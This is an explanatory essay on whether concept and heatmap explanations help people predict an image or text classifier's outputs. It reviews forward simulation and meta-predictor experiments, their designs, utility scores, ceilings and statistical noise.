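# Do concept explanations help people predict a classifier? Forward simulation and meta-predictor experiments

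## What it means to predict a classifier, and why concept explanations are tested this way

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. One way to test whether an explanation has taught people how a classifier works is to show them some inputs with the classifier's outputs, then ask them to predict its outputs for inputs they have not seen. The usual example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier on a skewed set of husky and wolf photographs. The classifier looked accurate, but it had learned to detect snow. According to a University of California, Irvine report of a talk by Singh, it labelled pictures with snow "wolf" and pictures without snow "husky". If people are asked what it will output for a new photograph of a husky in a snowy yard, the correct answer is "wolf", but someone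 who knows dogs and nothing about this classifier will answer "husky".

In symbols, the classifier is *f*, the photograph is *x*, and the thing to predict is *f*(*x*).

Explanations of image classifiers mostly take the form of pixel attributions, which are heatmaps showing which parts of an image most influenced the output. For the husky in the yard, a good heatmap would light up the ground and leave the dog dark. A concept explanation describes the classifier in terms of recurring features such as "snow" or "pointed ear", and usually presents each feature as a few crops from example images, or as a word or two. (Concept extraction methods find such features in the model's internal activations without labelled concepts.)

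*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If the heatmap highlights an animal's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to a pointed tip or a narrow base. Concept explanations are meant to supply that missing information, and prediction experiments are one way to test whether they do so for actual people.

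Explanations also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls an explanation global if it conveys the patterns a model follows in general, and local if it gives the reasons for one decision, such as rejecting a particular loan application. "Snow means wolf" is a global explanation, and a heatmap of one photograph is a local one. Concept explanations can be either. A list of the features that matter for the class "wolf" is global, while a list of the features the classifier found in one photograph, and how much each contributed, is local. Predicting the classifier's output on new inputs requires global knowledge, so a local explanation helps only if the person generalises from it.

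### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Forward simulation means predicting a model's output for a given input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. They also describe counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees the output as well and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. For the husky in the yard, a correct answer would be "take away the snow".

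Later papers use "counterfactual simulation" in a slightly different sense. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants study the explanation for an input, then predict the classifier's output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term the same way. In the snow example, the experimenter would remove the snow and the participant would predict the new output.

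*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) includes both forward simulation and the original counterfactual task in one questionnaire. The classifier flags students who try to game an algebra tutoring program. Each input, or clip, is a grid of 24 yes-or-no features over five consecutive student actions. The explanation is a set of smaller grids, each showing a three-action pattern that the classifier has learned to associate with gaming. In the forward task, participants say whether the classifier would flag a clip and which pattern it matches. In the counterfactual task, they see the classifier's label and pick from a list the one change that would flip it, such as removing feature 19 from action 4.

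In both tasks the target is the classifier's output, and the true label is irrelevant. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition includes the condition "regardless of the true output", and the husky example shows why. If the true label were the target, a participant who answered "husky" from knowledge of dogs would be marked right and one who had worked out the snow rule would be marked wrong, so an accurate explanation of a bad classifier would look harmful. Colin and colleagues left true labels out of their materials and criticised an earlier design for showing them, arguing that the labels serve no purpose and can bias participants.

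The same point applies when a language model replaces the human participant. In one set of prompts, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) told the language model to reproduce a text classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", and renamed the "Label" field "Model's prediction". Without such an instruction, a capable reader may well choose the label they think is correct instead of predicting the classifier's output.

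### Why prediction counts as evidence of understanding

The idea that interpretability means predictability comes from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016). In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, they called a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their paper was about choosing examples that help people understand a large dataset, including typical examples and examples that the typical ones don't represent. In their pilot study, people assigned a new image to a group.

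A year later Been Kim, now writing with Doshi-Velez, made prediction part of a general scheme for testing explanations. They complained that the field was judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it", and sorted the alternatives by who takes part and what they do. In the most expensive tests, domain experts use the explanation in their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The least expensive involve no participants and use a formal property such as sparsity as a proxy for interpretability. Forward simulation falls between these, with lay people doing a simplified task. It costs far less than a trial with doctors and, unlike a sparsity score, can show whether people understand the explanation.

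Colin and colleagues argue for treating prediction as understanding. They observe that people readily call a linear classifier interpretable because its rules are simple enough to remember and apply to any input. In their view, understanding a model means being able to apply its rules in this way. They call a person who tries to do so a meta-predictor, written *ψ*, who succeeds on an input *x* when *ψ*(*x*) matches the classifier's output, *f*(*x*).

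Testing whether people can predict a classifier is useful because it can expose two different defects in an explanation. The explanation may be too complex to use, as a complete list of a network's parameters would be despite being perfectly faithful, or it may be easy to understand but misdescribe the network. Participants will predict badly in either case. Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't reliably reveal either defect. Hase and Bansal found that users' quality ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them in counterfactual simulation.

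*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) objects to the 2016 definition by asking which tools the user may have. A user allowed any tool could run an identical copy of the network and predict it perfectly, which would make every network interpretable. But if all tools were banned, most of modern science would fail the test, because scientists depend on instruments. The paper grants that the definition is unambiguous for image recognition, where human vision is the understood tool. That seems to me enough for experiments, where participants have their eyes, their memory and whatever the experimenter shows them, and the results apply to people with the same resources.

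*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) classes the definition as informal and proposes a stricter one, which compares two ways of getting from an input *x* to an answer in human terms. The first translates *x* into a form the person can understand and uses the person's mental model *ψ* to predict the answer. The second runs the real model *f* on *x* and translates its output. If *τ* stands for the translations, the person can predict the model if *ψ*(*τ*(*x*)) = *τ*(*f*(*x*)), meaning that the two answers match. A forward simulation experiment estimates how often they match.

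### What a correct prediction leaves open

Prior knowledge is the most obvious way to predict a classifier well without having learned anything about it. A person who can tell a husky from a wolf will predict the husky classifier's output on every photograph it gets right, whether or not there is snow. If the classifier were right on 90% of the test photographs, that person would score 90%. Colin and colleagues dealt with this by choosing photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which reduces the score of anyone relying only on knowledge of the animals to chance.

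*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and used a task about which people have no prior knowledge. Its 200 participants looked at wobbly curves and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The "AI" was a fixed rule that assigned a curve to class A if it contained a small peak and class B if it contained a small valley. The random wobble around this feature produced bumps of about the same size. A heatmap marked where to look without revealing the class. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted 20 more without it, and then described in their own words what the AI was using.

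The study tested heatmaps on time series, so it isn't direct evidence about concept explanations, but it does show that people can predict a classifier well without understanding it. With fully accurate heatmaps, the mean score was 69%, against 50% for guessing, but the mean is misleading because participants split into one cluster that did well and another near chance. Of the 51 people in that condition, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right. Of those 23, twelve named the correct rule, nine named a wrong one, and two reported no pattern.

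Other people named the rule correctly but predicted poorly. When the researchers shifted the heatmaps so that only 85% of the highlighted stretch covered the real feature, nine of the 17 people who named the rule correctly gave fewer than 16 right answers. Some of this mismatch is probably noise, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge, because a passing mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer and an abstract shape in a curve is hard to put into words. The nine good predictors who gave the wrong rule may have known more than they wrote down. Even so, a high score is weaker evidence of what someone understands than the 2016 definition suggests.

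Self-reports were a worse measure of understanding. Participants scored 54% with heatmaps at 70% overlap and 53% with heatmaps at 55% overlap, barely better than guessing. Yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

Pinto and Paquette raise a different worry, that a person can apply the parameters of a simple enough model mechanically. Someone could compare the grids in their questionnaire square by square and answer every item correctly without knowing that the squares represent things students do. Whether that counts as understanding depends on the purpose of the explanation. It would be enough for checking the classifier's arithmetic, but would be little help to a teacher deciding whether the classifier is fair to a student.

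Baer and colleagues treat prediction as a minimal requirement for explanations, which seems right. An explanation that cannot help people predict a model under controlled conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice, though one that can help may still leave them with a wrong idea of the model's rule.

### Recognising a concept is a different task

Many human tests of concept explanations measure whether people can recognise the concepts, without testing whether they can predict the classifier. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, tested their own image classifier, which learns its concepts during training. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, in which they chose the image that best completed a set illustrating one concept, spotted the intruder in such a set, or named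 the concept. Participants did better with this classifier's concepts than with those of a rival method, BotCL, by up to 25% at spotting intruders and up to 64% at completing sets. They also agreed more closely on names.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used a matching task, again to compare their own method with others. Fifty-eight participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts. They chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with an older method, ACE, and 34% with MCD. These rates should not be compared with a 20% chance baseline, because participants could pick up to three candidates or abstain. Participants also judged 70% of the ConEx concepts recognisable, compared with 50% for ACE and 62% for MCD.

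None of these tasks requires participants to predict the classifier's output. In the ConEx matching task, all five candidates come from the same class, so a participant could get every item right without learning anything that distinguishes that class from another.

Doshi-Velez and Kim count intruder-spotting as a form of forward simulation, but their example is a topic model, a program that sorts the words of a document collection into themes. The list of words is the topic model's output, so a person who spots the planted word has told the real output from a corrupted one. A classifier's concepts are intermediate steps towards its output, which is a label, so a person can recognise a concept without knowing which label the classifier will give.

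A coherent concept may have almost no effect on the classifier's decision. For example, De Santis and colleagues' model correctly labels a photograph as a dark-eyed junco, a small bird, and one of the concepts it detects is a tree trunk. Anyone could name that concept or pick out an unrelated image from a set of trunk pictures. But the trunk has little to do with which bird this is, and a participant who recognised it and took it for a clue would predict the model's label less accurately.

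Even when "snow" does matter to the classifier, someone who sees it on a list of important features still has to find out which class it counts towards, and what happens when the photograph also contains something that counts towards the other class. The curve experiment illustrates how hard the first of these can be. Accurate heatmaps showed participants the right stretch of the curve, so they only had to discover that peaks went with one class and valleys with the other. Even so, 28 of 51 failed to reach 16 correct answers.

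An explanation can also fail to convey a concept that was extracted correctly. Suppose the crops chosen to illustrate "snow" are all close-ups of bright ground. A participant might reasonably take the concept to be "white" and predict "wolf" for a husky on a white carpet. *ConSim* (2025) argues that existing metrics often judge the set of concepts but neglect how well the explanation communicates them. It instead scores the final predictions, so a fault in either the concepts or their presentation lowers the score.

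## How a meta-predictor experiment is run

Colin and colleagues give each participant a short online course, in three sessions, on predicting one classifier's output. In the learning phase of each session, the participant studies five images, each shown with the classifier's output. In the test phase, the participant predicts the classifier's output for seven new images. Over the whole course, the participant studies 15 images and makes 21 predictions.

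The conditions differ in what participants see during training. The baseline group sees only each image and the classifier's output. Explanation groups also see an explanation of that output, which in the 2022 study was always a heatmap. The control group sees a picture that resembles a heatmap but is unrelated to the classifier. No participant sees explanations during the test phase or true labels at any point.

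Every question has two possible answers, because Colin and colleagues thought that more classes would overload participants. The format works for any classifier, even one with many classes, because the experimenter can ask whether its output will be a given class or something else.

The researchers test people after each session to measure how well they predict after 5, 10 and 15 examples. They divide accuracy with explanations by baseline accuracy to get a utility score. One person's result is weak evidence, since someone guessing at random would get at least five of seven answers right about 23% of the time. A group of 30 gives 210 answers per session. At an accuracy near 65%, chance would still typically move the group's accuracy by three percentage points or more, so the design can detect large differences between explanations but not small ones.

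### Why the explanations disappear at test

Experimenters hide explanations during the test mainly to prevent leakage, which happens when an explanation gives away the answer without teaching how the model works. Suppose a heatmap method coloured its maps red when the classifier's output was "wolf" and blue when it was "husky". A participant who could see the map for each test photograph would get every answer right without learning that the classifier relies on snow.

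Real methods can come close to this. One is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their husky classifier. LIME approximates a classifier around a single input with a weighted sum of features and shows the user the weights. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation also gives a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. They identify three studies from 2018 and 2019 in which people predicted outputs for the same inputs that the explanations described.

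If the explanation is absent at test, participants have to apply a rule they learned from the training images to a new image. "Snow means wolf" carries over to a new photograph, but "the classifier used the bottom left corner of this one" may not. The test therefore measures what people retain from explanations they saw earlier. This makes it less realistic, because someone using an explanation at work would normally have it in front of them.

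When explanations are hidden during the test phase, a participant who has forgotten the training images looks the same as one who never understood them. Hase and Bansal had people study 16 examples and did not let them look back while predicting, and some participants complained that they could not remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues therefore added a reservoir, a display of training examples that participants can consult while predicting. It contains no test images, so it cannot reveal an answer. But it holds only the last five examples, so by the third session participants must remember anything useful from the first ten.

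### Why each person sees only one condition

Colin and colleagues put each participant in a single condition. If the same people predicted first without explanations and then with them, practice alone might raise their scores in the second round. This design also lets a researcher add a method later by recruiting one new group and comparing it with the existing results, though the comparison is fair only if the new recruits resemble the earlier participants. Colin and colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method for each task.

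A drawback of using separate groups is that a group that happens to contain more attentive people will look as if it had the better explanation. Colin and colleagues aimed for 30 people in each condition to reduce this risk.

The experiment includes a baseline condition because people can learn a good deal from examples alone. Someone who sees several snowy photographs classified as "wolf" may work out the rule unaided. An explanation should get credit only for helping people predict the classifier "beyond simply observing how it classifies images", as Colin and colleagues put it.

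The control condition tests whether a colourful picture beside each photograph helps by making participants look longer or try harder, whatever the picture contains. The control pictures were maps of the parts of an image that stand out visually. An algorithm computes these maps from the image alone, without using the classifier, so any benefit would have to come from extra attention or effort. There was little sign of a benefit, as the control group did slightly worse than the baseline group on two of the three tasks and slightly better on the third.

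Colin and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That is plausible, but a control that lowers scores is less neutral than a placebo should be. In a photograph of a husky on snow, the dog usually stands out most. A map that marks the dog draws attention away from the feature the classifier uses, and this harm could hide a small benefit from engagement. The condition still improved on the earlier experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Hase and Bansal, which had no comparable control.

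### Participants, pay and screening

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for money. Each received $1.40 for about five to eight minutes of work, or $10.50 to $16.80 an hour. They had 36 images to work through, so they could spend at most about 13 seconds on each on average. The experiment therefore measures what lay people pick up quickly, and an explanation that helps more after long study would be at a disadvantage.

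To exclude people who were not trying, Colin and colleagues set qualifications for workers, started with a practice session and a quiz, and included catch trials, which are questions that anyone paying attention should get right.

The study's headline figure is 1,150 participants, but its analyses cover only 723: 242 in the husky task, 240 in the leaf task and 241 in the fox task. The reported statistical tests are consistent with these counts. For example, the husky task's comparison of eight conditions has F(7, 234), which implies 234 + 8 = 242 people. The eight conditions were the baseline, the control and six pixel attribution methods developed by others.

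Colin and colleagues do not break down the larger number. It most likely counts everyone who took part, including 427 people (37%) whom screening then removed. Removing that many people could distort the comparison if some explanations caused more people to fail the checks than others. The people left in those conditions would be unusually attentive, which would make the explanations they saw look better than they were.

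### The three tasks

Each task represents a different reason for wanting an explanation: finding a bias, learning an unfamiliar strategy, or understanding a model's mistakes.

The bias task is based on the husky and wolf classifier. To make the original, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from Inception, an image network made by Google. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

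In their own experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's outputs and said whether they trusted it and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with explanations and answered again. They were never asked to predict the classifier's output. The number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. No group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some of that change may have come from the second look.

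Colin and colleagues used the same type of network and a similar set of photographs, but asked people to predict the classifier's outputs instead of asking about trust. They also had to change the mix of examples. In the original experiment, the classifier was right about eight of the ten photographs, so a person could have predicted 80% of its outputs just by naming the animal.

The leaf task tests whether an explanation can teach people a strategy they do not already know. The images come from a collection of more than 7,500 cleared leaves, which botanists have bleached, stained and mounted on slides to make the veins visible. According to Penn State's *Leaf mysteries revealed through computers eye*, a computer vision system trained on the collection could sort leaves into 19 plant families with 72% accuracy, against about 5% by chance. Thomas Serre, who worked on that system and co-authored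 the meta-predictor study, suggested that computers might discover visual features that botanists had missed.

Colin and colleagues chose two families, Betulaceae (the birch family) and Celastraceae (the spindle family), that people cannot tell apart by the overall shape of their leaves, so participants had to use less obvious features, such as the veins or the leaf's edge. The researchers did not control for prior knowledge, since they expected few Mechanical Turk workers to be botanists.

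That expectation is reasonable, but participants may not have learned which features the classifier uses. A person who has learned to recognise birch leaves will predict the classifier's output correctly whenever the classifier is right about a leaf, even if the two rely on different features. In the husky task, learning to recognise the animals does not help in this way.

For the task about mistakes, the researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet50, a widely used network already trained on it. They chose ImageNet partly because an earlier study had found that heatmaps did not help people there, and they wanted to see whether a better experimental design would change the result. They picked the kit fox and the red fox because the network confuses these two classes often enough to supply plenty of errors. This task has no planted shortcut like the snow.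 Participants have to work out why a network that performs well in general gets these animals wrong.

### Why knowing the animals gets you 50%

The husky and fox tasks both use an even mix of correct and incorrect outputs, so participants can't reliably predict the classifier from prior knowledge alone. For example, if the classifier labels two of four husky and wolf photographs correctly, a participant who always names the true animal will predict only two of the four outputs.

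| Photograph | Classifier's output | Prediction from knowing the animals | Prediction from the snow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | Wolf (correct) | Wolf (correct) |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wolf (incorrect) | Husky (correct) |
| Husky on snow | Wolf | Husky (incorrect) | Wolf (correct) |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky (correct) | Husky (correct) |

A person who names the animal predicts the classifier's output correctly only when the classifier is right, which is half the time, whereas someone who has found the snow rule does so every time.

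People who are shaky on the difference between the animals also end up at 50%. Let *a* be the probability that a person identifies an animal correctly, and assume that this does not depend on whether the classifier is right about it. With only two possible answers, the person and the classifier agree if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of agreement is

½ × *a* + ½ × (1 − *a*) = ½,

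whatever the value of *a*.

The assumption about *a* matters because people who tend to misidentify the same animals as the classifier will agree with it more than half the time without understanding it. Suppose a person mistakes 5% of the foxes that the classifier gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. Agreement is then ½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.30, or 62.5%. This is unlikely to be much of a problem in the husky task, where the background causes the errors and the animals may be easy to identify. It is more likely to matter with foxes, because a photograph that confuses a good network may show a fox that is hard to identify. Shared errors would also raise scores in the baseline condition, so they would not by themselves make an explanation look useful.

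### The earlier design, and what it found

Hase and Bansal had adopted several of these precautions two years before Colin and colleagues. In their forward simulation test, people predicted outputs for inputs that the explanations did not describe, and the researchers compared their scores with a baseline from examples shown without explanations. Participants had to answer every question, so an explanation that covered only a few cases gained no advantage. The inputs were balanced more strictly than in the 2022 study, with equal numbers of correct positive, incorrect positive, correct negative and incorrect negative outputs. This also meant that anyone who always gave the same answer would score 50%.

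In the forward test, each participant served as their own baseline. Participants first studied 16 examples with the true labels and the classifier's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The researchers treated the change in accuracy between the two rounds as the effect of the explanations.

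Their counterfactual test also had two rounds. In the first, participants saw an input, its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the classifier's output for the edited version. In the second, they repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. The explanation alone could not reveal the answer, because the edit changed the output in half the cases.

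Hase and Bansal paid 32 undergraduates $15 an hour to take the tests in person. All had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal dropped three people for low screening scores or implausibly fast work, and tested ten people a second time with a different method and dataset, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers. One classifier labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

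They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave weights to individual words or other features.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits that would flip the output.
- Prototype showed the most similar case from a set that the model had learned to use as reference points.
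- Composite combined the other four.

Other researchers developed LIME and Anchor, and Hase and Bansal developed or adapted the other three methods themselves. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. Every answer counts twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
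|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant at the 5% level: LIME on income records (p = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = .032). With 20 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result even if no explanation had any effect. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Prototype in the counterfactual test runs from about 1 to 18 points. Hase and Bansal advise caution and acknowledge that some of the other methods may work.

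Before seeing explanations, participants in the forward test were almost 70% accurate, which is surprisingly high because the data were balanced so that guessing the true label would give 50%. Either they learned a lot from 16 unexplained examples, or the classifiers tended to fail on inputs that people also found ambiguous. Since participants scored this high without explanations, a score above 50% is not evidence that an explanation worked.

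Colin and colleagues object that everyone predicted without explanations before predicting with them. Practice would tend to raise the second score and make the explanations look more useful than they were. The objection therefore gives little reason to think that the methods that showed no gain were actually helpful, unless participants were also getting tired, and it casts more doubt on the two positive results. But every method was tested in the same order, so practice alone would not explain why LIME gained 11 points on income records while Composite gained almost nothing.

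The Prototype condition is this study's closest equivalent to a concept explanation, because it explains an output by pointing to something the model has learned to detect. The model in this condition turns each input into a list of numbers, compares that list with stored prototypes (40 per class for film reviews and 20 per class for income records), and outputs the class of the closest one. Participants see that prototype, along with any features that contributed strongly to the match.

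In one item, the original review was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had labelled positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. The prototype was a review that called another film not great but acceptable, and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the important words. Both words remained after the edit, which correctly suggested that the model would still label the review positive. Three of six answers to this item were right before the explanations, and five of six were right with Prototype or LIME.

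A prototype is a whole review or personal record, while the concepts that later studies tested are usually parts or properties that many inputs share. The prototype model is also itself a classifier, built to decide by comparing inputs with stored cases. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether the same kind of explanation could describe an ordinary network that works in some other way.

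Prototypes helped in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test, where the estimate was slightly negative, with a confidence interval from about −12 to +7 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may be useful only when people can see them next to the input. If so, this matters for concept explanations too, because participants in the 2022 protocol can no longer see the explanation when they make a prediction.

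## How the learning gain is scored

For people who have trained on *K* images, the utility score of Colin and colleagues is

Utility-*K* = P(*ψ*(K)(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / P(*ψ*(0)(*x*) = *f*(*x*)),

where P is the proportion of test images predicted correctly. The person *ψ*(K) has studied *K* images with explanations. The symbol *ψ*(0) is a little misleading, because it stands for someone who has studied the same *K* images without explanations, and not for someone who has studied nothing. A score of 1 means that the explanation made no difference, and a score of 1.2 means 20% more correct predictions than the baseline group made.

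The highest score in the 2022 study came from Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, in the husky task:

| | After 5 images | After 10 images | After 15 images | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| Grad-CAM accuracy | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Utility-*K* | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 | |

Utility-*K* measures a group's performance relative to the baseline group, which is also learning. Grad-CAM's score fell between the first and second tests even though its group improved by eight points, because the baseline group improved by more than ten.

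Colin and colleagues say that they score each method by plotting Utility-*K* against *K* and taking the area under the curve. Their published scores closely match a ratio, mean accuracy with the method divided by mean baseline accuracy. This ratio reproduces 19 of the 21 aggregate scores in the study and misses the other two by 0.01. For Grad-CAM, the ratio is 82.5 / 61.6, or 1.34, which is the published score, while the area is 13.3, or 1.33 after dividing by the width of the curve. The difference is clearer for the heatmap method Integrated Gradients. Its published score and ratio are both 1.15, while the average of its three Utility-*K* values is 1.16 and its rescaled area is 1.14. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reran the protocol with new participants to test their own concept extraction method, and they define the aggregate as average accuracy over the three sessions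 divided by the baseline. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion, but the ratio is the better choice for recomputing the scores.

### The ceiling

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so Utility cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline accuracy. A task that people predict well without help therefore leaves little room for a high score. Suppose one explanation is tested on a hard task and another on an easy one, with these invented results:

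| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 75% | 96% |
| Utility | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Highest possible Utility | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | 50% | 80% |

People were still wrong on 25% of the images with the first explanation and 4% with the second, even though the first scored much higher on Utility.

In the real study, baseline accuracy averaged 61.6% in the husky task and 75.2% in the leaf task, so the highest possible scores were 1.62 and 1.33. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on huskies, which is higher than a perfect explanation could have scored on leaves.

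### The share of the gap closed

The last row of the invented table uses a different formula:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The learning gain can be scored as the fraction of the baseline group's errors that the explanation removes. This fraction is 0 if the explanation makes no difference and 1 if everyone predicts perfectly, whatever the baseline. Grad-CAM removed 54% of the errors in the husky task. The choice of formula can reverse a comparison between tasks. SmoothGrad, another heatmap method, had a higher Utility for huskies (1.20) than for leaves (1.13), but it removed 32% of the errors for huskies and 40% for leaves.

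Within a single task, every method has the same baseline, so Utility, the share of the gap closed, and the plain difference in accuracy all rank the methods in the same order.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same formula under the name Normalized Simulatability Gain. They test whether a language model's explanation of its own answer helps other language models predict its answer to a similar question. They argue for the formula because even an excellent explanation can add only a few points when baseline accuracy is high. Across 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 36.5% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy. These ranges give quite different impressions of the same data, which is a good reason to report the accuracies alongside any score.

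Mayne and colleagues warn that the formula becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%. With a baseline of 90%, an error of five points in the measured gain shifts the score by 50 points. The score is also lopsided, because it cannot rise above 100% but falls to −200% if an explanation lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%.

The formula also assumes that people could in principle reach 100%. Baer and colleagues point out that this may be false even in their curve task, where the rule is simple, because the random wobble sometimes hides the peak or valley. For a real network, nobody knows the highest score people could reach. If the highest possible score on some task is 90%, the baseline is 60% and an explanation brings people to 75%, the formula gives 37.5%, although people have made half of the possible improvement.

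### How much of a score is noise

Each condition in the 2022 study has about 30 people who make 21 predictions each, or 630 predictions. If every prediction independently had an 85% chance of being right, the standard error of the group's accuracy would be

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 630) = 0.014,

or 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error √2 times as large, which is 2 points. On this reckoning a gap of five or six points between two explanations would probably be real.

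That estimate is too optimistic because it doesn't account for differences among the 30 people. In Geng and colleagues' husky task, the standard deviation of participants' accuracy was 17 to 24 points, depending on the condition. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 11 points over 21 questions. With 30 people per group and a standard deviation of 19 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, more than twice the standard error from trial noise alone.

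The extra spread probably arises because some people work out the rule and others never do. The curve experiment by Baer and colleagues fits this. The standard deviation was 24 points among people who saw fully accurate heatmaps, some of whom scored very high, and 12.5 points among those who saw the least accurate ones, none of whom scored above 75%. When an explanation helps only some people, the average score is therefore harder to measure precisely.

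Before collecting data, Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per condition would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 points, assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points and a one-tailed test. The same calculation for 30 people gives about 11 points. From the husky baseline of 61.6%, an 11-point gain is a Utility of 1.18, so a method with a true Utility of 1.10 would usually have been indistinguishable from no explanation. Even the larger groups were too small for one comparison in the curve study. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% overlap than with full overlap, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.

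Dividing by the baseline adds an error that all the methods share. If the 30 people in the baseline group happened to be a little worse at predicting the classifier, every explanation in that task gets a higher score. Had the husky baseline been 65% instead of 61.6%, Grad-CAM would have scored 1.27, and every other method's score would have dropped in the same proportion. This error doesn't affect comparisons between explanations, but it does affect claims that an explanation is better than none, which Utility is meant to test.

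### What a small set of test images adds

Recruiting more people reduces the noise from differences between people, but not the noise from the choice of test images. If everyone in a task sees the same 21 test images, each image accounts for almost five percentage points of the final accuracy. Learning "snow means wolf" from an explanation will help people a lot on photographs where the snow is obvious, and perhaps not at all where a grey patch could be snow or gravel. Another set of 21 photographs would contain a different mix of clear and ambiguous cases.

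Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 40 points on half of all possible images and by nothing on the other half, so its true average benefit is 20 points. Across random sets of 21 test images, the measured benefit would have a standard deviation of 20 / √21, or 4.4 points, even with unlimited participants. That is nearly as large as the error from having only 30 participants. The measured benefit also depends on which training images are chosen, since a lucky set of 15 could make a rule easy to spot.

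One remedy is to repeat the experiment with new images. *ConSim*, which uses language models as participants, draws five separate sets of 40 examples for each combination of dataset and classifier, half for learning and half for testing. This is easy with a language model, but with people it would require either five times as many participants or showing different images to different members of each group.

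Another approach is to include the questions in the statistical model. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how 316 people interpreted AI explanations, analysed each answer with a model in which the chance of a correct answer varied by participant and by question. This accounts for questions that are hard for everybody. The model would also need to let the explanation's effect vary by question to account for an explanation that helps more on some questions than others. Neither Colin and colleagues nor Geng and colleagues describe an analysis of this kind. Their p-values therefore support conclusions about new people looking at the same images, but are weaker evidence about new images.

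### Which statistical test to use

Colin and colleagues used an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether all the conditions in each task could have the same true mean. ANOVA divides the variation between the group means by the variation among people within the groups. The result, *F*, should be close to 1 if the conditions make no difference. In the husky task, *F* was 9.19 (p < .001), so at least one condition differed from the others.

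ANOVA does not identify which conditions differ. Eight conditions make 28 possible pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would very likely produce some false positives. Tukey's honestly significant difference test addresses this by estimating how far apart the highest and lowest of eight means would typically fall by chance, and applying that standard to every pair. Three heatmap methods differed significantly from the husky baseline: Grad-CAM (p < .001), Occlusion (p = .01) and SmoothGrad (p = .034).

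A reader can't infer significance from the Utility score. Integrated Gradients was significantly better than the baseline in the leaf task, where it scored 1.11 (p = .03), but not in the husky task, where it scored higher, at 1.15.

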